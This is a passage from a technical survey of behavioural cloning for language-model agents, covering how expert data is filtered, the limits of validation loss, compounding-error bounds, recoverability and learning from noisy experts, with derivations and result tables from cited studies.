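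Training on poor play can leave a model worse than it was before training. In Darkest Dungeon, Park and colleagues' larger model scored 87% before any training and 92% after training on 110,000 examples from high-scoring games. Adding 110,000 examples from low-scoring games to the training data lowered its score to 40%.

The usual way to filter expert data is to keep only successful runs. This leaves in lucky guesses, since an agent that buys the first white T-shirt it finds without checking the price will sometimes be right. It also discards good moves from runs that failed later. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 attempt 11,338 WebShop tasks. It completed 4,106, mainly easier ones. GPT-4 tried to look at the next page of results in 16.8% of tasks but rarely went on to succeed in them. A learner cloned from the successes therefore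 had few examples of turning the page to learn from, and often picked an unsuitable product from the first page.

Lan and colleagues recover the useful moves by restarting the learner from up to five evenly spaced points in each expert run. If the learner fails from the beginning but succeeds after the expert's first four actions, those actions probably helped, so they go into the training data with the learner's successful ending. If the learner then fails from a later point, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The learner trains on a recovery from that point, if any run has found one, but not on the actions that led there.

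The learner was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The table gives success rates on WebShop, using either all the expert runs or a random quarter of them, and on ScienceWorld.

| Training data | WebShop, full set | WebShop, quarter | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert runs | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert runs | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Also the learner's own successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
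| Also useful actions from failed expert runs | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| Also runs by the cheaper GPT-3.5 | 62.0% | 50.0% | – |

Filtering helped on the full WebShop set but made no difference on the quarter-size set, where only 1,045 successes remained. Adding the useful actions from failed runs raised scores by about five or six points in every setting. This used the same number of practice attempts per task as the row above, while the GPT-3.5 row used nearly twice as many. Lan and colleagues give no error bars, and they picked the best model from several rounds of training, which may inflate the results. Their method also requires an environment that can restart from any point, which rules out most live websites.

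### Why a lower loss can mean a worse agent

Trainers often choose between versions of a model by validation loss, the loss on expert recordings held back from training. Caccia and colleagues found this to be a poor way to choose. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate 32,000 successful episodes by two larger models in WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. They trained it twice at each of several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights.

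On new versions of tasks from the training set, the learning rate with the worst predictions of expert trajectories had the best success rate. On entirely new tasks, all the learning rates ended up with similar predictive accuracy. Yet the one with intermediate accuracy left the model almost unable to do any tasks, both in WorkArena and in a simpler set of web tasks.

In one run, the model performed best on new tasks after 5,120 training examples. After 10,240, it began every attempt at one task by clicking on element a324, which appeared in the prompt only as an example of how to format an answer. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and it completed just one task.

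Validation loss can miss this kind of failure because it measures predictions along the expert's path. At each step, the model receives the expert's earlier text, including any reasoning the expert wrote before the action. A model that would skip the reasoning when acting alone can still predict the expert's next action from it. The loss also averages over all tokens, so one wrong click may barely change it, even if that click decides the episode.

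In the NetHack experiments, by contrast, models with lower loss reliably scored higher. The two results don't conflict, because Tuyls and colleagues compared the best models at each computing budget, trained from scratch to output only moves, while Caccia and colleagues changed the learning rate of a pretrained model that also wrote reasoning. The WorkArena study used one small model and two runs per setting, which is too little to establish how common the problem is. It is still a good reason to choose between versions of an agent by running them on tasks, and to use validation loss mainly to spot runs that have plainly failed.

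### Copying the decision without the prose

Much of the loss on a language model's recordings comes from the expert's wording. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, measured this for small web agents learning from GPT-5.5. For a response of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the average surprise per token is

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

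and *perplexity* is $e^{S(y)}$. GPT-5.5's corrections had several times the perplexity of the learner's own text, and up to about ten times in the reasoning. The gap was much smaller for the actions. Ordinary training on these corrections would therefore go mostly into imitating GPT-5.5's prose, with only a few per cent of the loss coming from the actions that fixed the mistakes.

GPT-5.5 is available only as a service that returns text, so a trainer can't use its token probabilities. Ishmam and Marino used its text instead. They first trained the learner to imitate GPT-5.5's successful runs, then let it attempt the training tasks. For each failure, GPT-5.5 found the earliest mistake and rewrote the learner's response at that step and every later one. It was given three samples of the learner's writing to imitate and instructed to change only the wording, not the decision. The training loss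 gave more weight to the parts of the reasoning that made the corrected action more likely, and discouraged the learner from departing from its usual way of writing.

They tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 103 tasks, three times each.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning actions only | 9.7% |
| Cloning full responses | 29.8% |
| Corrections in GPT-5.5's style | 33.0% |
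| Corrections in the learner's style | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5's corrections, reworded by the learner | 25.9% |

The difference between the two styles of GPT-5.5's corrections is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. The corrections came from only 15 failed episodes. The quality of the editor also mattered. When the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B was the editor, success was 26.9%, lower than with cloning alone.

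### When a clone can beat its expert

The cloning loss does not reward a learner for doing better than the expert. It is lowest when the learner takes each action exactly as often as the expert does, including the mistakes. A clone can still outperform the expert in some circumstances.

A clone can outperform its expert when the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose a task takes eight actions, the expert gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake loses the episode. The expert wins $0.8^8$, or 17%, of its episodes. A clone that reproduces these probabilities and samples its actions from them also wins 17%. If it instead always takes the most likely action, it wins every time, because the right action is the most common one at every turn. This fails when the expert's mistakes are systematic. If the expert makes the same mistake 60% of the time at one particular turn, a clone that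 always takes the most likely action will never get that turn right, while the expert does 40% of the time.

Filtering by outcome can also lift a clone above its expert. Among the successful runs, the share of each action becomes

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{win} \mid h)}.$$

Suppose the expert uses two search phrases equally often, and one leads to a win 60% of the time and the other 20%. The expert wins 40% of its episodes. The better phrase appears in 75% of the successful episodes, so a clone trained only on these wins 50% of the time, provided it plays the rest of the episode as well as the expert. Filtering can't add an action the expert never tries, and a task the expert never completes contributes no training data.

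The WebShop results fit this account. GPT-4 completed 35.6% of the test tasks. The clone trained on all of GPT-4's runs completed about as many, while the clone trained only on its successful runs completed 11 percentage points more. Some of that lead may come from specialisation, since the clone had trained on thousands of WebShop episodes and GPT-4 had not.

Other clones do much worse than the expert because they still lack its skills. GPT-5.5 completed 70.9% of Ishmam and Marino's tasks, compared with 41.1% for their best learner. The expert's own mistakes explain little of that gap, because when GPT-5.5 took over the 15 failed training episodes at the first mistake, it completed 14 of them. Caccia and colleagues' clone learned to fill in unfamiliar forms well, which resembled its training tasks, but it struggled to navigate between pages. It often made no progress on the kinds of task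 that the original model could not do at all.

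## Why small errors compound: the classical argument

ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van, was an early case where cloning required more than good examples. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, which showed the road from many positions. The next step was to train on a real driver, and Pomerleau warned that the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

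Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned to steer a van by predicting a person's steering from small camera images while the person drove for about five minutes. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recording had no examples of steering near the edge. To supply them, software shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the recorded steering to bring the van back to the centre. The trained network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

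The trick works because geometry gives the right steering for a shifted image. No such formula gives the right action for a web form that an agent has half filled in with the wrong details. More recordings of good driving don't solve the problem either. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a clone for a racing game that predicted the driver's steering about as well on new recordings as on its training data. It still failed three or four times a lap, and even with a very large training set it failed several times.

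### From one mistake to $\varepsilon T^2$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much damage such mistakes can do. In its setting, an agent receives a penalty between 0 and 1 on every turn of an episode of $T$ turns. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches on turn $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its average over all turns. This average is the error rate that a trainer can measure on recordings of the expert.

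The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake, much as Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, sets it out:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner takes the same actions as the expert. It therefore meets the states the expert would meet and pays the same costs.
2. The probability that the first mistake comes on turn $i$ is at most $\varepsilon_i$. The probability of a mistake by turn $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.
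3. After a mistake, the learner may be in states the expert never visited, where its training error guarantees nothing. In the worst case it pays 1 on every turn from then on, while the expert would have paid 0. The extra cost on turn $t$ is therefore at most the probability in step 2.
4. Adding up the extra cost over all turns gives the bound.

With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the sum is

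$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of turns on which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of turns a mistake can spoil. A mistake on turn $i$ can spoil only the remaining $T-i+1$ turns, but the last step of the sum counts every mistake as if it came on the first turn.

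The total cost can't exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, which is 2% for a 50-turn episode. A language agent can easily exceed that rate without playing badly, because even a sensible departure from the expert counts as a mistake.

### An example that reaches the bound

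Small errors do this much damage in some tasks. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with three states, which one can picture as a hall with a room on each side. The expert starts in the hall, goes into the left-hand room and stays there, receiving a reward of 1 on every later turn. The right-hand room gives no reward. The learner enters the right-hand room with probability $\varepsilon T$ and stays in whichever room it enters.

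On the expert's path, the learner has an error rate of $\varepsilon T$ on the first turn and 0 on the other $T-1$ turns, for an average of $\varepsilon$. But with probability $\varepsilon T$ it loses the reward from all $T-1$ later turns, so its expected loss is $\varepsilon T(T-1)$. With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it goes the wrong way in half of all episodes and loses 24.5 on average, close to the bound of 25. In the right-hand room, the learner's action also differs from the one the expert would take, but the training error doesn't include this mistake because the expert never goes there.

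This example puts all the error on the one turn where it does the most damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite an older example in which the errors are spread evenly. A learner labels a sequence in which every label should be the same. It copies its own previous label, but switches to the other one with probability $\varepsilon$. After one switch, every label is wrong until it switches back. For 50 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their formula gives 9.4 wrong labels on average. A test that supplied the correct previous label each time would predict only 0.5.

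### Fifty turns with a 1% error rate

The same error rate can lead to very different losses. With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$. Now suppose that the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake on every turn, independently of the others, and that it can never repair one. It then loses 1 on the turn of its first mistake and on every turn after that, so its expected loss is

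$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 10.9.$$

Most of the difference from 25 comes from timing. Mistakes are as likely late in the episode as early, and late mistakes spoil fewer turns, which alone lowers the figure to 12.75. The rest comes from episodes with more than one mistake, which the bound counts more than once.

If the learner can repair its mistakes, the loss is far smaller. Suppose each mistake wastes two turns, such as one to open the wrong cabinet and one to go back. The learner makes 0.5 mistakes per episode on average, so it loses about one turn. The table shows how these figures change with episode length when the error rate stays at 1%.

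| Turns | Bound | Loss if no mistake can be repaired | Loss if each mistake costs two turns | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 22.2% |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 1 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 2 | 63.4% |

Doubling the number of turns quadruples the bound. It multiplies the loss by about 3.5 if the learner can't repair its mistakes, but only doubles it if each mistake loses two turns. Bagnell therefore recommends thinking of $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep having effects. An agent may take hundreds of actions and still have a short effective horizon if it can usually undo what it has just done.

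### When the only reward is a win

Language agents often receive a single reward at the end: the test suite passes or it doesn't. The first two steps of the proof still hold, but there is now only one turn on which the agent can lose anything. The outer sum therefore disappears, leaving

$$P(\text{learner wins}) \ge P(\text{expert wins}) - \varepsilon T.$$

If the expert always wins and the learner has a 1% error rate per turn, the learner's chance of failure over 50 turns is at most 0.5. If its mistakes are also independent and any one of them loses the episode, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$. At a fixed error rate, the bound grows linearly with the number of turns, while the actual failure rate levels off as it approaches 100%.

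Discussions of language agents often cite the quadratic bound without saying that it applies to a cost the agent can incur on every turn, such as the number of actions that differ from the expert's. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* repeats the classical warning that a per-turn error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow into a cost of order $\varepsilon T^2$. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, likewise write that imitation error can grow quadratically in the worst case, but they score each episode as a success or a failure. The quadratic bound doesn't describe the success rates that both papers report.

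Linear growth is still a serious problem for long tasks. For this bound to guarantee that cloning adds no more than 10 percentage points to the failure rate, the error rate must be no higher than 0.2% for 50 turns and 0.02% for 500. These requirements are stricter than necessary if the agent can recover from some of its mistakes, and later analyses identify conditions under which the loss doesn't grow with the horizon.

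### Recoverability

*Recoverability*, written $\mu$, measures how much a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*(h, a)$ be the expected reward from state $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ and the expert plays the rest of the episode. Then $\mu$ is the smallest number for which

$$Q^*(h, \pi^*(h)) - Q^*(h, a) \le \mu$$

for every state and action. A small $\mu$ means that the expert can recover cheaply from any single mistake. If each turn is worth 1 and the expert needs two turns to undo the worst possible mistake, $\mu$ is 2. If nobody can leave the right-hand room in Janson's example, $\mu$ is $T-1$.

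Ross, Gordon and Bagnell use this quantity to derive a better bound, on the condition that the learner makes few mistakes in the states it reaches itself. Call its error rate in those states $\varepsilon'$. Now imagine an agent that lets the learner play the first $t$ turns and the expert play the rest. At $t = 0$ this agent is the expert, and at $t = T$ it is the learner. Raising $t$ by one changes who decides on a single turn. The learner makes that decision in a state it reached itself, and the expert then finishes the episode, so a wrong choice costs at most $\mu$. Adding up all $T$ changes gives

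$$\text{total loss} \le \mu T \varepsilon'.$$

With $T = 50$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\mu = 2$, the loss is at most 1. If $\mu$ is as large as $T$, the bound returns to 25.

Janson proves the quadratic bound with a similar argument, with the roles of expert and learner swapped. It counts the learner's mistakes in the expert's states and then lets the learner finish the episode. The learner may play badly after a mistake, so each one can lower the total reward by as much as $T$.

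**A low $\mu$ alone does not protect a cloned policy, because cloning controls $\varepsilon$ and the better bound requires a low $\varepsilon'$.** Driving has a small $\mu$ because a human driver can easily steer back from the edge of the road. But without the shifted images, ALVINN would have had no examples of this correction to learn from.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that this gap is real. For any method that uses only $N$ expert recordings, there is a task with $|S|$ distinct states on which the loss is of order $|S|T^2/N$, even when the expert would lose at most one turn's reward from a single wrong action. A learner that can act for itself and ask the expert about the states it reaches, as in DAgger (dataset aggregation), can reduce the loss to order $\mu|S|T/N$, where $\mu$ is the most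 reward the expert would lose from a single wrong action. But according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asking doesn't help in the worst case if some mistakes are irreversible.

The worst cases in these proofs assume that a learner shown the right action in one state learns nothing about what to do in others. A pretrained language model can often work out what to do in states the recordings don't cover, so the results probably overstate its difficulties. They still show that a clone may be unable to recover from mistakes even when the expert can.

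For a single win-or-lose reward, $\mu$ is the largest possible drop in the expert's chance of winning, so it can't exceed 1. It can be much larger than the effect of a typical mistake. In the egg game, opening the wrong cabinet on turn 3 hardly matters, because the player has 47 turns left. But a wasted move on turn 50 loses the game if one more correct action would have won it. That alone makes $\mu$ equal to 1, even if most mistakes barely lower the chance of winning.

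### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts alone. This shift is not always harmful. For example, a learner that opens a cabinet the expert never opened is in a new state, but it may still respond correctly by looking somewhere else.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that distribution shift in a language agent can come from the environment or from the agent's own writing. If the agent wrongly writes that the egg is in the fridge, that error becomes part of every later state, even if the room hasn't changed.

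In text generation, where each token is an action, the same mismatch is called *exposure bias*. A language model is trained to predict the next token from text that someone else wrote, a procedure called teacher forcing, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own tokens. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behavioural cloning with a particular choice of loss.

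They also measured the effect in GPT-2, using a fine-tuned copy of the model as the expert. The total error grew faster than the length of the text. When the model always chose the most likely token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation, and when it sampled, the total was 39% higher. The worst-case bound would allow it to be hundreds of times higher for passages of up to 512 tokens.

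Distribution shift can cause *compounding error*, in which one mistake puts the learner in an unfamiliar state where it is more likely to make another, and the total loss grows faster than the number of turns. A success rate that falls with task length is not evidence of compounding, because independent mistakes produce the same pattern without distribution shift. For example, an agent with a constant 1% chance of a fatal mistake on each turn completes 78% of 25-turn tasks but only 37% of 100-turn tasks.

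A success rate can hide compounding too. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 20% afterwards. Over 50 turns it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, against 0.5 for an agent that stays at 1%. But if a single mistake loses the episode, both agents win 60.5% of the time. They also have the same error rate on the expert's recordings, since neither has made a mistake yet in those states.

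One way to tell them apart is to compare how often an agent makes mistakes before and after its first one. This can mislead if some tasks are harder than others, because an agent that makes an early mistake on a hard task would probably have made more anyway. A cleaner test would run the agent twice from the same point in the same task, once with a mistake inserted and once without. If it did worse after the mistake, an expert could take over from that state. If the expert also failed, that would suggest a dead end that the learner must avoid reaching, whereas success would show that recovery was possible and the learner lacked the skill.

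## When the classical argument holds and when it fails

The classical bound starts from an error rate per turn, which a trainer can't set directly. A trainer can only choose how many recordings to collect and how to train on them, so it is more practical to ask how many recordings a clone needs as episodes get longer. That number depends on the loss, on whether the learner's model class contains the expert's policy (*realizability*), and on how often the expert makes mistakes.

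### Counting mistakes by the episode

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the log loss, which is the loss language agents train on. They assume that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R$, that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that its policy is one of the $|\Theta|$ policies the learner can represent. After training on $N$ recordings, except with probability $\delta$,

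$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{learner's reward} \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the formula. For a win-or-lose task ($R = 1$) with a million possible policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 recordings guarantee that the learner's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether an episode lasts 50 turns or 500. The formula gives no useful number for a real language model, because a model with a billion 16-bit weights has a $\log|\Theta|$ of up to about 11 billion. The result is still useful for showing how the loss scales.

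The proof has three steps:

1. Minimising the summed log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes, taken whole, most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation with one sample per episode.
2. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the learner's distribution over episodes, $P$, can lie from the expert's, $Q$. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, $D^2 = \sum_\tau \big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2$, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. With high probability it is at most $2\log(|\Theta|/\delta)/N$.
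3. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until they first disagree they meet the same states, so $q$ is the same whichever of them is playing. An episode with no disagreement loses nothing and any other loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $Rq$. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, $q$ is at most $4D^2$.

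The third step avoids the extra factor of $T$. To see where that factor came from, suppose that 2% of 50-turn episodes contain a disagreement. If each of those has only one, the error rate per turn is 0.04%, and multiplying by 50 correctly gives the share of episodes with a disagreement, 2%. If the learner disagrees on every turn of those episodes, the error rate per turn is 2%, and multiplying by 50 gives 100%, although 98% of episodes contain no disagreement. The older analysis combined the highest error rate the data allow with the most damage each error could do, but under these assumptions the two don't occur together.

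Janson's two-room example is still valid, but a learner trained on more than a handful of recordings that all start with a left turn is unlikely to turn right half the time. The classical bound applies to a fixed error rate and the newer one to a fixed number of recordings. If an agent's chance of a first mistake on each turn stays at 1% as tasks get longer, the agent will fail more often. With a fixed number of recordings, and if the other assumptions hold, that chance should fall as episodes get longer.

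### Shared weights, rewards and random experts

Two features of the problem decide whether the horizon comes back: how the total reward scales, and whether the learner uses the same parameters on every turn. Foster and colleagues give these upper bounds, up to constants:

| | Same parameters on every turn | Separate parameters for each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$, whatever the length | $R\log\lvert\Theta\rvert / N$ | $TR\log\lvert\Theta_1\rvert / N$ |
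| Reward of up to 1 on every turn | $T\log\lvert\Theta\rvert / N$ | $T^2\log\lvert\Theta_1\rvert / N$ |

Here $|\Theta_1|$ is the largest number of policies available for any single turn. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that asking the expert for help makes a difference in the quadratic case. When each turn has separate parameters, what the learner picks up on turn 3 doesn't help it on turn 4. A transformer uses the same weights on every turn, so a language agent with a single win-or-lose reward belongs in the top left cell.

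With shared parameters and a reward on every turn, no method can improve on order $T/N$ for every task and policy class, even if the learner can query the expert in states it reaches itself and a single wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1. This removes much of the theoretical case for querying the expert, at least as far as the horizon is concerned.

Querying the expert can still help for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an episode has only two turns. The expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response on the second turn is simple, whatever the first move was. A clone needs many recordings to learn the complicated pattern, whereas a learner that can query the expert can play the first move badly and learn the correction from a few queries.

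Learning is slower when the expert acts at random, as a language model does when it samples text. If the total reward is at most $R$, the loss after $N$ recordings is of order $R\sqrt{\log|\Theta|/N}$ in the worst case, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. This bound still doesn't depend on the horizon $T$. The horizon does matter when there is a reward on every turn. A clone may then need of order $T^2$ recordings to learn anything useful, and querying the expert doesn't remove this requirement in general.

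### Four experiments on longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training learners on fixed numbers of recordings while varying episode length. They gave each learner the same architecture as its expert, so that it could in principle copy the expert exactly, and rescaled rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every length.

Two of the tasks, Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, don't get harder as they get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated figure has to keep walking, and in Beamrider, a player keeps shooting enemies. As the task length increased from 50 to 500 steps, the loss relative to the expert barely changed in Walker2d and shrank in Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. In a game of steering a car around obstacles, the loss rose slightly with length.

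The fourth task was to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order, and a single wrong bracket lost the whole reward. The expert and learner were small GPT-2 models. The loss clearly rose with length on this task. Foster and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their theorem, because longer strings require a more complicated expert, which effectively increases $\log|\Theta|$. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert's weights grew with length, and much more for brackets than for the car.

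The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough proxy for complexity. The bracket task is also the one most like a language agent's work. In a 200-turn programming task, the agent usually has to keep track of more files, earlier decisions and half-finished changes than in a 20-turn task. A longer task can therefore affect the loss by making the policy harder to learn, even when the horizon does not appear in the formula.

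### When no model in the class fits

Realizability fails if the learner is too small to reproduce the expert, or if the expert acts on information the learner never receives. More recordings can't fix either problem. The best one can then hope for is a learner that is nearly as good as the best policy in its class:

$$D^2(\text{learner}, \text{expert}) \le C \cdot D^2(\text{best policy in the class}, \text{expert}) + \text{a term that shrinks with } N.$$

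Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, for the log loss, the factor $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon $T$, even with unlimited data. It also grows with $\log W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the probability the expert gives an action and the probability a policy in the class gives it. $C$ can even be infinite, because if an otherwise good policy gives zero probability to something the expert does once, its log loss is infinite and training will reject it.

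Any method that builds up the policy one step at a time, including some that learn by interaction, can provably suffer a factor $C$ of order $T$, so the log loss isn't the main problem. The proof uses a class with separate parameters for each step and a best policy that is already extremely close to the expert, so it isn't a direct prediction for transformers. A constant $C$ is statistically possible with a method that compares pairs of policies on whole episodes, but searching over all pairs is impractical for a neural network.

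For a win-or-lose task, the gap in success rate is at most of order $D$ rather than $D^2$, so a factor of $T$ in the formula becomes a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ in the gap. If the best available policy has $D = 0.01$, then, ignoring constants, a clone's gap is guaranteed to be at most 10 percentage points at $T = 100$ and 50 at $T = 2{,}500$.

A step in these results can be a single token, and full-length ALFWorld episodes run to over 20,000 tokens, although the agent writes only some of them. Treating a whole turn as one step gives fewer steps, but $W$ for a turn can be as large as the product of the ratios for its tokens, so $T\log W$ can stay the same.

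Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, worked out how much of this growth an efficient algorithm can avoid. They study a simplified model that generates binary sequences using fixed features and a single set of $d$ parameters. Their algorithm reduces the factor to order $\sqrt{T}$, or order $d$ if that is smaller, by limiting how much a few badly fitting sequences can change the parameters. They also prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$ for every $d$.

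They give an example of how the log loss goes wrong. A model with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 writes sequences of $T$ bits in two contexts. In the common context, the correct output is a series of fair coin flips. In the rare context, which has probability $1/T$, it is all 1s. Setting $\theta = 0$ is exactly right in the common context and fails only in the rare one, so the overall error is tiny. But the log loss in the rare context adds up over all $T$ bits, which offsets the context's rarity, and the total is lowest at $\theta = 1$. This biases the coin flips in the common context. For $T = 10{,}000$, the squared distance is about 0.06 at $\theta = 1$, around 300 times the 0.0002 at $\theta = 0$. The model also still fails in the rare context at $\theta = 1$, because it writes each 1 with a probability of only 0.73 and will practically never write 10,000 in a row.

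No distribution shift is involved here, because the model's own mistakes never lead it into unfamiliar states. It also has unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For a language agent, the equivalent would be a few very long recordings that the model can't fit, such as sessions in which the expert relied on information the model can't see. Training would push the shared weights towards fitting these recordings, making the model worse at ordinary tasks. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in agents, but it is a reason to remove such recordings.

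### When the expert slips

The theorem for realizable experts promises only that the clone will match the expert who made the recordings, including that expert's mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a trainer who wants to do better than that. In their model, an expert follows a good policy $\pi^*$ but on each turn has a probability $\eta$ of taking an action from some other distribution $\nu$:

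$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid h) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid h) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid h).$$

The recordings come from this error-prone expert, and the goal is to match what $\pi^*$ would have achieved without the slips. In the worst case, the number of recordings a learner needs grows by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even when the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. Provably, no method using only recordings can avoid exponential growth. The table shows the factor for three slip rates.

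| Slip rate per turn | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 32,000 |
| 10% | 240 | 1.7 billion |

The growth becomes severe once $\eta$ is well above $1/T$, which is when most recordings contain a slip. At a slip rate of 5% per turn, about one 200-turn recording in 28,500 has no slips. After a slip, the recording may continue through states that a careful expert would never reach. The late stages of a clean episode are then almost absent from the data, however many recordings there are.

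This exponential growth arises when the learner has to outperform the expert. The earlier theorem still applies if the learner only has to match the error-prone expert, but matching that expert may not be worth much. If every slip lost the episode, an expert that slipped on 5% of turns would win only 7.7% of 50-turn tasks.

Filtering by outcome doesn't avoid the problem either. In the same example, a trainer who kept only wins would need 13 attempts for each usable 50-turn recording and 28,500 for each 200-turn one. The problem is less severe when the expert can correct its mistakes, because successful recordings then include the mistakes and their corrections. The lower bound is for tasks constructed to be difficult, and many agent tasks allow such corrections.

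### Asking the expert on the learner's own path

If the expert is queried in states that the learner reaches, a mistake by the expert makes a label wrong but doesn't change the learner's path through the episode. For example, if the expert gives a wrong answer on turn 10, the learner still moves on to turn 11 by its own action. The expert's errors no longer accumulate within an episode, and with enough queries the learner can average them out.

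Sriraman and colleagues prove this for an algorithm they call NAIL. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to $T^2$ in the general case, instead of exponentially. In favourable cases, comparing the underlying distances gives a penalty of only $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, which is a factor of 1.1 at a 5% slip rate, whatever the horizon.

The main guarantee assumes that the learner knows both the slip rate and the distribution of wrong actions, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. This assumption is unnecessary if $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in a given state and the right action is clearly more common than any single wrong one. In that case, a second algorithm needs a number of episodes that doesn't depend on the horizon. Typing errors scattered over many keys would satisfy the second condition, but an expert that usually misreads the same error message in the same way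 would not, because the learner cannot distinguish the mistake from the intended policy.

In the first of two experiments, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out its intermediate results. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error on each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. This noise is harsher than the noise in the theorems, and a chain of 30 tokens would contain no errors only about once in 800 attempts. Most methods succeeded with a clean expert, and cloning learned fastest. With the noisy expert, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions.

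Standard *on-policy distillation*, which trains the learner on its own outputs to match the expert's token probabilities, also failed with the noisy expert. It differed from NAIL mainly in sampling tokens during training, whereas NAIL's learner always chose its most likely token. In this experiment, the learner therefore had to avoid random sampling errors as well as train on its own states.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The expert was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the learner was one with 270 million. The clean expert, sampled at temperature 1, had 59.9% accuracy. The noisy expert, sampled at temperature 4, had 0%, because the higher temperature makes unlikely tokens much more common. All the methods that used the learner's own outputs clearly beat cloning even with the clean expert. With the noisy expert, only one version of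 NAIL learned to solve any problems.

The GSM8K result with the clean expert can't be due to the kind of noise in the theorems. Misspecification is a more likely explanation, because a learner about a quarter of the expert's size may be unable to copy it exactly. The noisy case is less hopeless than the 0% suggests, because raising the temperature doesn't change the expert's most likely token at any step, so the good answer can still be recovered from its probabilities. When a human expert makes mistakes, there are no such probabilities to recover it from. Neither experiment involved an agent receiving observations from an environment.

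### Querying has horizon problems of its own

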